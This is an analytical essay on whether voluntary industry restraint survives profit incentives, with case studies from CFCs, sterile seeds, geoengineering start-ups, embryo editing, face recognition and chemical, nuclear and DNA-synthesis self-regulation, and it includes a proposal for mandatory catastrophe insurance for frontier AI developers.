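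On 4 March 1988, DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, rejected a request from three American senators to keep the company's 1975 promise. On 15 March, an international panel of scientists organised by NASA reported that ozone was declining over the northern hemisphere as well. On 24 March, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs.

A popular explanation is that DuPont expected to earn more from substitutes. CFCs brought in about $600 million a year, about 2 percent of its revenue. The original patents had expired long ago and many firms made the same compounds, so profit margins were modest. The substitutes were harder to make and would sell for several times the price, but few customers would buy them while CFCs were available. Suppose a producer sells 100 tonnes of an old compound at a profit of $50 a tonne, and a ban would let it sell 50 tonnes of a new one at a profit of $500 a tonne.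 Its profit would rise from $5,000 to $25,000, but only if the ban also applied to its competitors.

This helps explain why DuPont supported a treaty, but it explains the decision of March 1988 less well. DuPont did not yet have substitutes ready for large-scale sale, it faced heavy investment in new plants, and rivals such as Britain's ICI were working on the same compounds. Commercial prospects can hardly have changed much between 4 and 24 March, but the scientific evidence did. The new findings also made stricter laws more likely, so DuPont may have given up a business it expected to lose anyway.

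GM and its partners fought to keep lead in petrol when the main alternative was a product that any distillery could make. DuPont eventually helped to end the CFC business, where only a few advanced chemical companies could make the substitutes. Restraint can therefore be easier when private firms capture a large share of the profits from a substitute, although a large share of the profits from the harmful product works against it.

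DuPont's record is poor evidence that a firm will keep a voluntary pledge when doing so would reduce its profits. Between 1975 and 1987, when keeping its pledge would have meant giving up sales that competitors could take, the company continued to produce CFCs. It acted on the pledge only after governments had agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which would restrict its competitors too.

### Monsanto and sterile seeds

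Seeds are an extreme case of the copying problem that Arrow described for inventions, because a farmer who buys them once can grow more. Hybrid maize gives seed companies some protection because its offspring yield less, but wheat, soybeans and cotton usually do not. If a farmer saves seed and buys only every fourth year, the company makes a quarter of the sales it would make if the farmer had to buy every year.

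In March 1998, the cotton-seed company Delta and Pine Land and the United States Department of Agriculture obtained a patent on a way to make farmers buy new seed every year. The method, which critics named "Terminator", adds a gene for a toxin that can act only late in a seed's development, and a stretch of DNA that blocks the gene. Before selling the seed, the company treats it with a chemical that triggers the removal of the blocking DNA. The farmer's crop then grows normally, but the toxin kills the embryos in the crop's seeds, so the farmer can sell the harvest but cannot replant it.

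The main purpose of sterile-seed technology was to let firms capture more of the value of the seeds they developed. It would not have fed anyone better, although its defenders argued that higher profits would pay for better crops and that sterile seeds would stop modified genes from spreading. It would probably have hurt farmers who saved seed, especially in poor countries. If private gain reliably defeats restraint, restraint should have failed in this case.

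Monsanto, which was trying to buy Delta and Pine Land, nevertheless promised in October 1999 not to sell sterile seeds. Its chief executive, Robert Shapiro, made the commitment in an open letter to Gordon Conway, the president of the Rockefeller Foundation, who had urged the company to give up the technology. In the letter, he did not rule out related methods that would switch off only a seed's added trait and leave the seed fertile.

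The pledge cost Monsanto no immediate income, because the technology was still years from the market. Monsanto also had less need for sterile seed because it could already use its gene patents and contracts with buyers to stop farmers from saving seed. In 2013, the Supreme Court confirmed in *Bowman v. Monsanto* that farmers could not reproduce the company's patented soybeans without permission. Sterile seed would have added the most protection where courts were weak and farmers were poor, which was also where it caused the most outrage.

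The cost of going ahead was unusually high for Monsanto. European consumers were turning against genetically modified food, and Terminator had become a symbol of what they disliked about it. A boycott would have hurt sales of all Monsanto's modified crops, so the penalty grew with the company's existing business, rather than being fixed as in the decision rule. Delta and Pine Land had less to protect, and said in 2000 that it was still developing the technology.

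Governments also called for restraint. In May 2000, members of the United Nations Convention on Biological Diversity recommended against approving field tests of such seeds until there was enough scientific evidence to assess them. They reaffirmed this in 2006, after some governments had pressed for case-by-case decisions. The recommendation is usually called a moratorium, but it is not legally binding, and the United States is not a member of the convention. Brazil and India have stricter national laws.

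By the mid-2000s Monsanto was describing its pledge more narrowly, as a commitment about food crops. This left out cotton, the main product of Delta and Pine Land. Monsanto completed its purchase of that company in 2007 and so acquired its rights to the method. Monsanto itself no longer exists. Bayer bought it in 2018, and it is uncertain how far Bayer considers itself bound in 2026 by a letter from Monsanto's head. The United Nations recommendation has no expiry date, so it stands until the member countries replace it.

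No company is known to have sold seeds of this kind. The original patent expired around 2015, so any seed company with the necessary skill could now use the method where national law allows it. Monsanto's promise never covered other companies. The public reaction of the late 1990s may partly explain why they haven't sold such seeds. They may also have had less to gain than the technology's purpose suggests, because patents, contracts and hybrids already give them most of what sterility would add.

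## Cases in which private profit arrived later

Leaded petrol and sterile seeds differed in how much money was at stake, but also in how many people they could hurt and how easily the public could picture the harm. Following one technology over time is a better test, because the danger and the moral objections stay roughly the same while the chance to profit changes. If only the share of the benefits that firms can capture rises, and restraint then fails, that rise is the most likely reason.

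In practice, the share of a technology's benefits that private firms can capture never changes alone. Over a decade, the technology usually also gets cheaper and more reliable, and people get used to the idea of it. One way to allow for these other changes is to compare firms with groups that could also break the norm but would not profit from it. Suppose that companies go from no outdoor tests to five after a market appears, while universities go from none to four. Profit then explains little of the increase, unless the companies paid for the universities' tests or provoked them. The order of events also helps, because profit cannot have caused a breach that came before anyone expected to earn anything.

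In solar geoengineering, human embryo editing and face recognition, private profit arrived after voluntary restraint had begun. These cases are also subject to selection bias, because a technology that became profitable while everyone continued to abstain would get less news coverage.

### Make Sunsets and the cooling credit

Solar geoengineering had no paying customers until 2022, when an American start-up called Make Sunsets began launching weather balloons filled with sulphur dioxide and selling "cooling credits". Each credit represents one gram of the gas, which the company claims will offset the warming from a tonne of carbon dioxide for a year. SRM360's *Make Sunsets* reports more than 870 buyers and more than 160 balloons since February 2023, carrying over 140 kg of sulphur dioxide in total. Mount Pinatubo released roughly a hundred million times as much, so nobody could measure the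 balloons' effect on the climate.

The credit addresses the problem of appropriability by giving buyers something they can own, since people enjoy a cooler planet whether or not they pay for it. But demand is weak. Even if the company had sold all 140,000 grams at $10 each, it would have earned only $1.4 million in total. SRM360 reports that no standards exist for verifying the cooling a credit represents, and that policymakers have been advised to ban credit sales. Kloosterman (2026), in *What happened to Make Sunsets?*, reported in December that the company had 13 months of cash left. It is still operating, but may have to stop for lack of customers.

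When Make Sunsets appeared, the new element was a way to charge, which the company borrowed from the market in carbon offsets. Venture capital firms, including Boost VC and Draper Associates, then invested in the company. Worry about the climate had also grown, so the idea sounded less outlandish than it would have in 1995. Falling cost does not explain the timing, since scientists and hobbyists had been flying high-altitude balloons for decades and sulphur dioxide was never expensive.

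Disapproval had little effect on the founders, who adopted the slogan "Make Earth Cool Again". A start-up that depends on publicity may even gain from being denounced, in which case the penalty P in the decision rule is close to zero or negative. Governments were a greater obstacle. After the company launched balloons in Mexico, the country announced in January 2023 that it would ban solar geoengineering. In April 2025 the United States Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) demanded information about the launches, though some experts suspected political motives. The company responded with the help of two former EPA lawyers, predicted that the agency would "stay out of our way" and launched five more balloons that month, according to Green Prophet. Tennessee had banned such releases in 2024, and Florida banned them in 2025.

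### Stardust's proprietary particles

Stardust Solutions is a far larger venture. Three Israeli physicists founded it in March 2023, and it has raised $75 million (Young, 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*). Lowercarbon Capital, a climate investment firm, led a $60 million round in October 2025, in which Exor, the Agnelli family's investment company, also invested. *Global cooling startup raises $60M to test sun-reflecting technology* (Hiar and Mathiesen, 2025) described the round as the largest ever for a company that aims to cool the Earth with particles.

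Stardust wants governments as its customers. SRM360's *Stardust* says that the company hopes to win contracts to make the particles, spread them in the stratosphere and monitor them, and that it has hired a lobbying firm in Washington. *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed* (Hiar, 2026) reports that the company aims to make billions of dollars. This is conceivable, because cooling the planet by one degree with sulphates would cost about $18 billion a year, and a contractor that ran the whole programme at a 10 percent margin would earn $1.8 billion a year. That profit is less than 0.2 percent of Heninger's lowest estimate of the yearly benefit, but it is enough to interest investors.

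Stardust's need for a material it could own may also have influenced its choice of particle. Researchers have mostly studied sulphates, which form naturally after volcanic eruptions and which no company can own. Stardust is seeking a patent on particles of amorphous silica and calcium carbonate. When it disclosed them in May 2026, SRM360's *Stardust Reveals Its Particles for Climate Cooling* collected other researchers' reactions. David Keith, who had once wanted to ban patents in this field, praised some of the chemistry. But he thought it would be very hard to make a risk-based case for starting with anything except sulphates, because a new particle has more unknown dangers.

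General Motors had faced a similar choice between lead and ethanol, of which it could control only lead. If Keith is right, private profit affects which version of a technology gets developed as well as how soon. There is also a technical case for solid particles. Sandro Vattioni of ETH Zurich, who doubts that a company should lead this research, says they might heat the stratosphere less than sulphates do. Yvette Ramos and Filipe Duarte Santos of the University of Lisbon examined the company's approach to intellectual property and concluded that patents did not seem central to it.

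Stardust has done little outdoor testing for its budget. In 2023 it told potential investors that it had already run outdoor experiments with "test particles" at low altitude. It now describes these as equipment checks with ordinary materials, such as the white smoke used in air shows. It planned to draw stratospheric air into an aircraft in April 2026 and test its particles inside, so that none would escape. According to later reports, it has no current plans for outdoor tests. So far, the money has ended restraint on developing the technology for sale but not on using it.

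Stardust has also written its own code of conduct. SRM360's *Stardust Publishes New Details on Its Climate Cooling Plans* reports criticism from April 2026. Shuchi Talati, who runs a non-profit on the governance of geoengineering, objected that nobody outside the company could verify whether it kept to its principles. Marianna Linz of Reflective, a research non-profit, said Stardust was in "clear violation" of its own commitment to transparency because it had not yet disclosed the particle. Stardust disclosed it the following month. Yanai Yedvab, the chief executive, says the aim is to let governments decide whether and when to deploy the technology.

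The investors may not want to wait for that decision. Gernot Wagner, a climate economist at Columbia University, warned that venture capital could "drive the timelines" (Temple, in *How one controversial startup hopes to cool the planet*). For now the pressure seems to go into lobbying and persuasion. Like Biogen in Cambridge, Stardust wants regulatory certainty (Just Security, *As Solar Geoengineering Enters its Startup Phase*). In December 2026 one of its founders, Amyad Spector, co-wrote *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* with Kushnir and two others. The article argued that engineered particles could help build the measuring tools that any decision would require.

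### Whether scientists relaxed as well

Academic restraint on geoengineering weakened too, beginning long before anyone could profit from the technology. Möller and Young (2026), in *Why we need to explore conflict and competition around solar geoengineering*, trace the taboo to the 1970s, when the Soviet Union and the United States negotiated a convention against using environmental modification as a weapon. The taboo lasted until Crutzen's 2006 essay, sixteen years before the first cooling credit.

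Public funding has since reached a similar scale to private funding. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £56.8 million, roughly what Stardust has raised, to find out whether cooling methods could ever be safe and governable. It will pay for a few small outdoor experiments, including one in which a balloon will expose mineral dust to the stratosphere inside a box and bring all of it back (SRM360's *Natural Materials for Stratospheric Aerosol Injection*). ARIA has no product to sell, so comparing companies with people who would not profit suggests that a good part of the change has a cause other than profit, most likely frustration with the slow pace of emissions cuts.

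The two groups are connected. Climate scientists at the University of Leeds began a modelling study with Stardust in early 2026 (University of Leeds, *Scientific advisory for Solar Radiation Modification*). In November, researchers, advocates and funders met privately in Iceland (Heatmap News, *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland*, 2026). Influence can also run the other way. In *Solar geoengineering for profit* (2025), a post based on discussions among supporters of an international non-use agreement, Hulme asked why advocates of geoengineering were surprised that a company had turned up.

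Outdoor research on solar radiation modification still meets resistance, whoever pays for it. In May 2024 the city council of Alameda, California, voted unanimously to halt a University of Washington experiment that sprayed salt particles over the sea, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* recounts. In *Planetary Power*, Lazard (2026) argues that states as well as firms increasingly pursue these technologies for a strategic edge. Climate alarm probably opened the field, and private money then greatly sped up one part of it, the development of a system for sale.

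### Editing embryos before there was a market

The gene-editing tool CRISPR, which cuts DNA at a chosen place so that scientists can rewrite it, made it realistic to alter a human embryo. Changes made that early reach every cell, including future eggs and sperm, so the child's descendants can inherit them. In March 2015 Paul Berg and David Baltimore, both organisers of the Asilomar conference, wrote in *Science* with other scientists to discourage any attempt to do this in patients. That December the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to go ahead until the method was safe and there was broad agreement in society.

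In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited in an attempt to make them resistant to HIV. A court sentenced him to three years in prison for illegal medical practice and said that he had pursued fame and profit. He did have business interests in genetics, but he had no embryo-editing product to sell. He broke the norm against such editing about seven years before companies openly set out to do the same, so a breach does not require commercial profit, and the hope of being first seems to have been enough for him.

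The reaction strengthened the norm. In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including Berg, called in *Nature* for a moratorium on gene-edited births, perhaps for five years. After that, governments would have to give public notice and consult before allowing any. Governments did not make the moratorium a formal treaty, but for the next six years nobody openly tried to build a business on gene-edited babies.

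### The companies of 2025

Several start-ups then appeared almost at once. "Suddenly, in 2025, there are more than one," the biologist Aleksei Mikhalchenko said in Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026). Preventive has about $30 million in funding, the most of any start-up that has disclosed a figure. Its investors include Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, and, according to *The Wall Street Journal*, Sam Altman of OpenAI.

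| Company | What it says it wants | Where things stand |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Genomics (at first Manhattan Project) | To end genetic disease | Launched in August 2025, closed in March 2026 |
| Origin Genomics | To correct genes behind severe inherited diseases | Launched in March 2026, says it will work only in the United States |
| Preventive | To find out whether editing can be safe | Reportedly considered working in the United Arab Emirates |
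| Bootstrap Bio | To make genetic technology as common as glasses, with intelligence part of the pitch | Considered trials on adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated zone in Honduras |

Cathy Tie, who co-founded Manhattan Genomics and then founded Origin, attributed the first company's closure to "co-founder conflict". None of these companies is known to have stopped for lack of customers, but they have not had the chance to look for any because they have nothing they may legally sell in the United States. In September 2026, Origin was still testing its technique on cells (Stein, 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*).

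The medical market looks too small to explain the investment. Couples who carry a genetic disease can usually have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Editing adds to this mainly when every embryo would inherit the disease. That applies to fewer than a dozen American births a year, according to a 2019 analysis of 19 disorders cited by Undark. At $100,000 each, a dozen births would bring in $1.2 million a year. There may be thousands of such couples in sub-Saharan Africa, where sickle cell disease is common, but few of them could pay much.

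The larger market for embryo editing is among people who don't need it. About 96,000 American births in 2023 followed in vitro fertilisation (IVF). If 5 percent of those parents paid $20,000 to edit out a risk or add an advantage, sales would be $96 million a year. The Center for Genetics and Society, which has long opposed editing embryos for reproduction, says in its *Q&A* that Manhattan Project's goal was a trillion-dollar business. Max Berry, the co-founder of another biotechnology company, told a meeting in Berkeley in June 2025 that there was "not really any benefit" in using embryo editing against disease, and titled a slide "Germline Genetic Modification is Only for Enhancement". Firms therefore have the most to gain from enhancement, which is the use that worries ethicists most and the one least likely to work soon, since traits such as intelligence depend on many genes and on upbringing.

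### Profit, technique or opinion

Better gene-editing methods are a serious alternative explanation for the timing. Early CRISPR methods cut both strands of the DNA and relied on the cell to repair them, which it often did badly. In one 2020 study, nearly nine in ten cells showed signs of edits in the wrong place. Two newer methods, base editing and prime editing, avoid cutting both strands. In a recent study of prime editing in ordinary body cells, unwanted insertions and deletions occurred in fewer than one in 500 edits. American regulators approved the first CRISPR-based treatment, for sickle cell disease, in 2023. An investor could reasonably have seen a more promising investment in 2025 than in 2018, even if the potential market had not changed.

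The main technical obstacle remains, however. CRISPR may edit some cells of an embryo and miss others. Doctors can test only a few cells without destroying the embryo, so they cannot be sure that the rest are sound.

Public opinion explains the timing less well, because the Pew survey that investors like to cite dates from 2020. Majorities in all 20 countries surveyed approved of editing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease, but majorities in 16 of them considered research on gene editing a misuse of technology. Political expectations did change in 2025. NPR (2025) reported that some observers expected the Trump administration to loosen the rules because it favoured both deregulation and IVF.

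Scientists' organisations continued to support restraint as companies relaxed theirs. In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing. In their editorial, they estimated that the necessary safety research would take much more than a decade, whereas Berry thought a well-funded team could "probably get this done" in 12 to 24 months. The Alliance represents gene and cell therapy companies. Like the incumbent in the decision rule, which has a $500 billion business, these companies have something to lose if a newcomer's accident turns the public against gene therapy.

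Some scientists have begun to say in private that the restrictions are too strict, according to a column republished by the Center for Genetics and Society. But the companies and the professional bodies disagree more here than in geoengineering, so profit is a more convincing part of the explanation. Improved techniques would have been available to both groups, but it was mainly the people building businesses who concluded that it was time to prepare for births.

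Tie also gave a version of the replacement excuse. The headline of her *Guardian* interview was "There is no way to stop this" (Kleeman (2026)). But the law has so far blocked clinical use in the United States. Since about 2015, Congress has attached a rider to its yearly spending bills that prevents the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Many other countries also forbid such pregnancies. The American rider does not stop privately funded laboratory work, and it lapses if Congress fails to renew it. The Center for Genetics and Society reports that Manhattan Genomics wanted the rider revised and that Tie has pointed to state "Right to Try" laws as a way around the federal restrictions.

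A private patent holder also helps to restrain human germline editing. The Broad Institute, which licenses base and prime editing, told Undark that its written licences prohibit any use for editing the human germline. Stanford had promised something similar for recombinant DNA. Where the patents apply, a company that wanted to sell edited babies would need either the Broad's permission or a different tool. Private firms' ability to capture a technology's benefits can support restraint when the owner of a key method earns its income elsewhere and wants to avoid scandal.

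### Face recognition

Large companies could recognise strangers' faces years before anyone sold the service widely. Eric Schmidt, then Google's chairman, said in 2011 that the company had built a face-recognition tool but withheld it because people could use it in very bad ways. In 2018 Google said it would not sell general-purpose face recognition until it had worked through the policy questions.

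Clearview AI, a start-up founded in 2017, went ahead. It copied photographs of people from Facebook and other sites without their permission and built a search engine that could identify a person from a photograph. It tried selling to several kinds of private buyer before it found its market in the police. When Kashmir Hill of *The New York Times* revealed the company's methods in January 2020, it had about three billion photographs and said that more than 600 law enforcement agencies had started using its search engine over the past year.

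Facial recognition had improved greatly in the meantime. In tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the best programs failed to find a match in 4 percent of searches in 2014 and in 0.2 percent in 2018. A small team could now build what had once required a laboratory at Google. That probably explains how a newcomer could enter the market, and the prospect of sales explains why it wanted to. Google had been able to enter the same market all along, but a scandal would have harmed it more because it had a much larger business to protect.

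The large companies became stricter after Clearview entered the market. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition. Amazon suspended police use of its software for a year, then extended the suspension indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until a federal law regulated it. This is the opposite of what the replacement excuse predicts, since a willing rival was already supplying the police.

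Shifting opinion determined when the companies made these decisions, but the decisions were easy because the companies gave up little profit. CNBC reported that face recognition had not brought IBM significant revenue, so of all these companies, IBM comes closest to having stopped for lack of paying customers. Amazon's best-known police client, a sheriff's office in Oregon, was paying about $7 a month in 2019, according to *The Washington Post*.

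Laws restrained Clearview after disapproval had failed to. Illinois has required consent for collecting face data since 2008, and in 2022 Clearview settled a lawsuit under that statute by agreeing not to sell its database to most private companies in the United States, though it kept its police customers. The Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview €30.5 million in 2024.

Meta's record comes closest to a before-and-after test within a single firm. Facebook used to suggest names for the people in users' photographs. After agreeing to pay $650 million to settle a case under the Illinois law, it shut the system down in November 2021 and promised to delete the face data of more than a billion people. The feature was convenient for users but earned little directly. Meta has since sold millions of pairs of camera glasses, and the ability to recognise acquaintances would be an obvious selling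 point for them. In 2024 two Harvard students showed that the glasses could be used to identify strangers on the street when connected to an existing face search engine.

*The New York Times* reported in February 2026 that Meta was planning to add face recognition to the glasses, possibly within the year, under the internal name "Name Tag". The company had considered the idea for its first glasses in 2021 but dropped it, partly for technical and ethical reasons. Before Meta returned to the idea, the technique improved and the glasses became a real business. This timing fits the appropriability hypothesis but does not prove it. Politics also mattered, since an internal document from 2025 suggested launching when the groups most likely to object would be busy with other concerns. This implies that Meta still expected a penalty and hoped to reduce it through timing.

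## Statistical studies of industry codes

Industry codes offer better evidence than individual cases on how often firms break their promises, because researchers can compare many firms that made a promise with many that did not, including firms too obscure for a case study. However, firms that adopt these codes usually promise to spend money on precautions rather than give up a product, so a firm that cheats gains the money it would have spent.

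### Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. The industry's main US trade association responded in October 1989 with a code called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. The code listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. For example, a firm had to keep reducing its waste but could decide by how much, and using less office paper might have counted.

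King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) tested whether the code reduced pollution, using the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file with the EPA. It covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of these firms belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals by toxicity, based on how much a company may spill before it must report the accident. The limit is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so arsenic counted 5,000 times as much per pound. They predicted each plant's emissions from its number of employees and its branch of the industry, and scored the plant by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

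Firms that polluted more than others in their branch were more likely to belong to Responsible Care. So were large firms and firms with well-known names, which had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. Members then improved their pollution scores more slowly than non-members. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. Progress sped up after 1990, but only among firms outside the programme.

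King and Lenox blamed the lack of sanctions. Members assessed their own progress, no outside check was required, and the association had not expelled anyone for falling short. A heavy polluter could therefore benefit from the reputation of membership without paying for cleaner plants. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". A stricter approach would have been difficult because antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish one another.

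The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between firms, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That comparison relied on the few firms that joined or left after 1990, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

### Less polluting or just safer?

Firms choose whether to join a code, which makes its effect hard to measure. If firms that struggle to reduce pollution join to learn from others, members will improve slowly even if the code helps them. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, dealt with this by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. For instance, local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey might lead Dow to join, and the code would then also cover its plant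 in Louisiana.

An early draft of their study found that, on average, the code did not reduce pollution relative to plant size. The published version, which covers 1988 to 2001, found that members' plants emitted 15.9 percent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants outside the programme. That would cancel three to four years of the industry's normal progress. The estimate evidently depends on the method, but neither version found an average benefit.

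The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69 percent. When they matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the estimate was 0.66 accidents, or about 15 percent of the same starting rate.

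One possible reason for the difference is that an explosion wrecks the firm's own plant and injures its own workers, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. In the decision rule, much of the harm from an accident therefore counts towards L, the loss that falls on the firm itself. A code that spreads good safety practice then helps firms do something already in their interest. This explanation fits the rule well, but nobody has tested it directly.

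The code also seems to have protected members' reputations. An accident at one chemical company can hurt the others. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that this spillover grew after the Bhopal disaster and shrank after the industry adopted its code. If members' emissions did not improve, outsiders may have given them too much credit, at least on pollution.

From 2005 the association required outside auditors to certify its members. If the lack of checks had been the main problem, this should have helped. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no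 significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. An auditor who checks whether a firm follows a list of practices can approve a plant that pollutes as much as before. Certification may still have had a small effect that these studies could not detect.

Certification under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, has a better record. *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets*, a study of thousands of American factories, found that companies adopting the standard were already cleaner than average and improved further afterward. Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, found that joining improved compliance with environmental law at about 3,700 American facilities. Responsible Care, by contrast, had attracted the dirtier firms, perhaps because they needed the respectability more and could get it without an audit.

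### Why nuclear plant owners policed one another

American nuclear operators built a much stricter system. After the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) on the recommendation of a panel set up by President Carter (Claims Journal, *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*, 2010). The title of Rees's standard history, *Hostages of Each Other*, describes the owners' motive. The public and the regulators had turned against the whole industry, so an owner could run its own plant perfectly and still suffer from an accident at someone else's.

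The owners also had little to gain from cutting corners. King and Lenox point out that there were few owners and that government regulation reduced economic competition. A utility that saved money on safety had little chance of using the savings to take customers from another utility. Utilities hardly competed for the value of nuclear power, unlike the AI laboratories in Gan's model, which compete for a prize.

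INPO inspects and grades plants and tells operators what to improve. It relies mostly on peer pressure, but Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, describes how insurance gives its inspections more force. An operator must belong to INPO to buy a policy from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which its policyholders own. The insurer uses INPO's inspections to decide whom to cover and how much to charge, so a poor grade costs the operator money. The other policyholders have a reason to insist on honest grades because they share the losses.

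Operators who ignore their peers also face the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can revoke a licence. According to King and Lenox, INPO twice chose to give the commission its own assessment of a plant, and the commission once ordered a shutdown. Trout reports that INPO once forced out a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer by leaking damaging information to the commission.

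Insurance alone had not led operators to organise to prevent accidents. They did so only after they had seen at Three Mile Island how much an accident could harm them. Another company, American Nuclear Insurers, already covered them for harm to the public when that accident happened. Since 1975 the law had also required all operators to help pay for a major accident at any plant, but only after it occurred.

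Rees considered the system highly successful, but researchers cannot test this statistically as they did Responsible Care. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in concentrated industries almost all firms tend to adopt a code at the same time, which leaves no outsiders for comparison. Federal regulators were also tightening their rules in these years. When a presidential commission considered a similar institute for offshore drilling after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, its co-chairman Bill Reilly said any such body would have to supplement strong federal regulation.

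### Insurance as a brake on AI

Trout argues that frontier developers are in a similar position to nuclear operators. One developer's disaster could turn the public and governments against all of them, yet each has a reason to leave the expensive precautions to others. A developer may also cause more damage than it could pay for, in which case the threat of lawsuits does not make it careful enough. If many developers each judge for themselves whether a system is safe, the most optimistic one may release it, even if all of them mean well.

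Trout proposes a law requiring the few leading developers to insure against specified catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure, for about $2 billion or more each. The law would forbid them to use their own insurance subsidiaries. Ordinary insurers would probably not cover much more than $500 million, so the government would encourage the developers to form a mutual like the nuclear one. If they didn't, it would make insurance companies pool the risk, which would cost the developers more. The mutual could inspect its members, pay for safety research and borrow engineers from them.

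There is some evidence that insurance can reduce serious accidents. Studies that Trout cites suggest it made catastrophic pollution less likely, for instance from leaking storage tanks, but sometimes increased small, frequent pollution. Insurers have done worse with risks that nobody had thought to price, such as business losses from pandemic lockdowns. Trout works for a company that insures AI. The company did not fund the research but could benefit from such a law.

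The price of the insurance would do little to slow a race between developers. If a developer's hurry raised the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by one percentage point, the expected harm would rise by $1 billion a year. But a fair premium on a $2 billion policy would rise by only $20 million, because the insurer would never pay more than $2 billion. A developer that hoped to win a market worth billions would willingly pay that. Trout also concedes that fair premiums would not remove the advantages of being first, and expects insurance to guarantee a minimum level of safety, not the ideal one.

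The insurer would have more influence through its power to refuse cover, since the law would bar an uninsured developer from operating. Refusing cover would take away the prize, like the penalty that worked in the model by Han and colleagues. The scheme would also be a regulatory brake, because the law would require developers to stay in the mutual even though they would run it.

### Screening orders for DNA

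Companies that make DNA to order could unknowingly help someone build a dangerous virus. In 2006 the *Guardian* journalist James Randerson had a short, harmless piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London, which showed how little some of these companies checked their orders. Several leading suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009. Its members promise to compare each gene order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and to check who the customer is. The consortium says its members account for about 80 percent of the world's capacity to make genes.

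Screening costs money and delays legitimate orders, so a supplier that skips it can charge less and deliver faster. But the profit from any one dangerous order is tiny compared with the damage a scandal would do if someone misused the product. The decision rule therefore favours restraint for a large supplier with a reputation to protect.

A later test still gave poor results. With the approval of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers. They reported in 2024 that 36 had shipped them. Only two suppliers refused, so at most two consortium members can have done so, however many were in the sample.

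The failure seems to have more to do with weak detection than with temptation. The fragments were legal to sell, and a supplier could have screened the order as the code required and still been fooled by the disguise, so the failure doesn't show that members broke their promise for money. A bigger penalty for cheating would not by itself improve detection.

Broad membership also gives less protection against the sale of dangerous DNA than it does against pollution. If firms with 80 percent of production halve their emissions, the total falls by 40 percent, but a person who wants dangerous DNA needs only one careless supplier. If each of 38 suppliers stopped 95 percent of such orders, and their mistakes were independent, someone who tried them all would have about an 86 percent chance of success.

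The American government long relied on voluntary guidance. In 2024 it announced that federally funded researchers would have to buy from suppliers that screen, which would have made screening profitable by steering customers to them. But in May 2025 an executive order called for officials to revise or replace these rules.

### What predicts compliance

Reviews that combine many programmes mostly find that promises alone achieve little. According to Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008), Darnall and Sides found, in evidence on more than 30,000 firms, that those outside voluntary environmental programmes performed 7.7 percent better than participants and 24 percent better than participants that monitored themselves. Coglianese and Nash (2016), in *Motivating Without Mandates*, found that voluntary programmes had small effects and that the best of them relied on community pressure and threats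 of regulation.

RSPB's *Using regulation as a last resort?* (2015) rated 161 voluntary schemes on how ambitious their targets were, how far they met them and how many firms took part. Of these schemes, 82 percent scored poorly on at least one measure. Among schemes that operated alongside other policies or under a credible threat of regulation, 34 percent had no poor scores on the measures assessed, compared with 8 percent of the rest. The RSPB is a conservation charity that favours regulation, and it lacked the data to rate most schemes on all three measures, but bias alone is unlikely to explain a fourfold difference.

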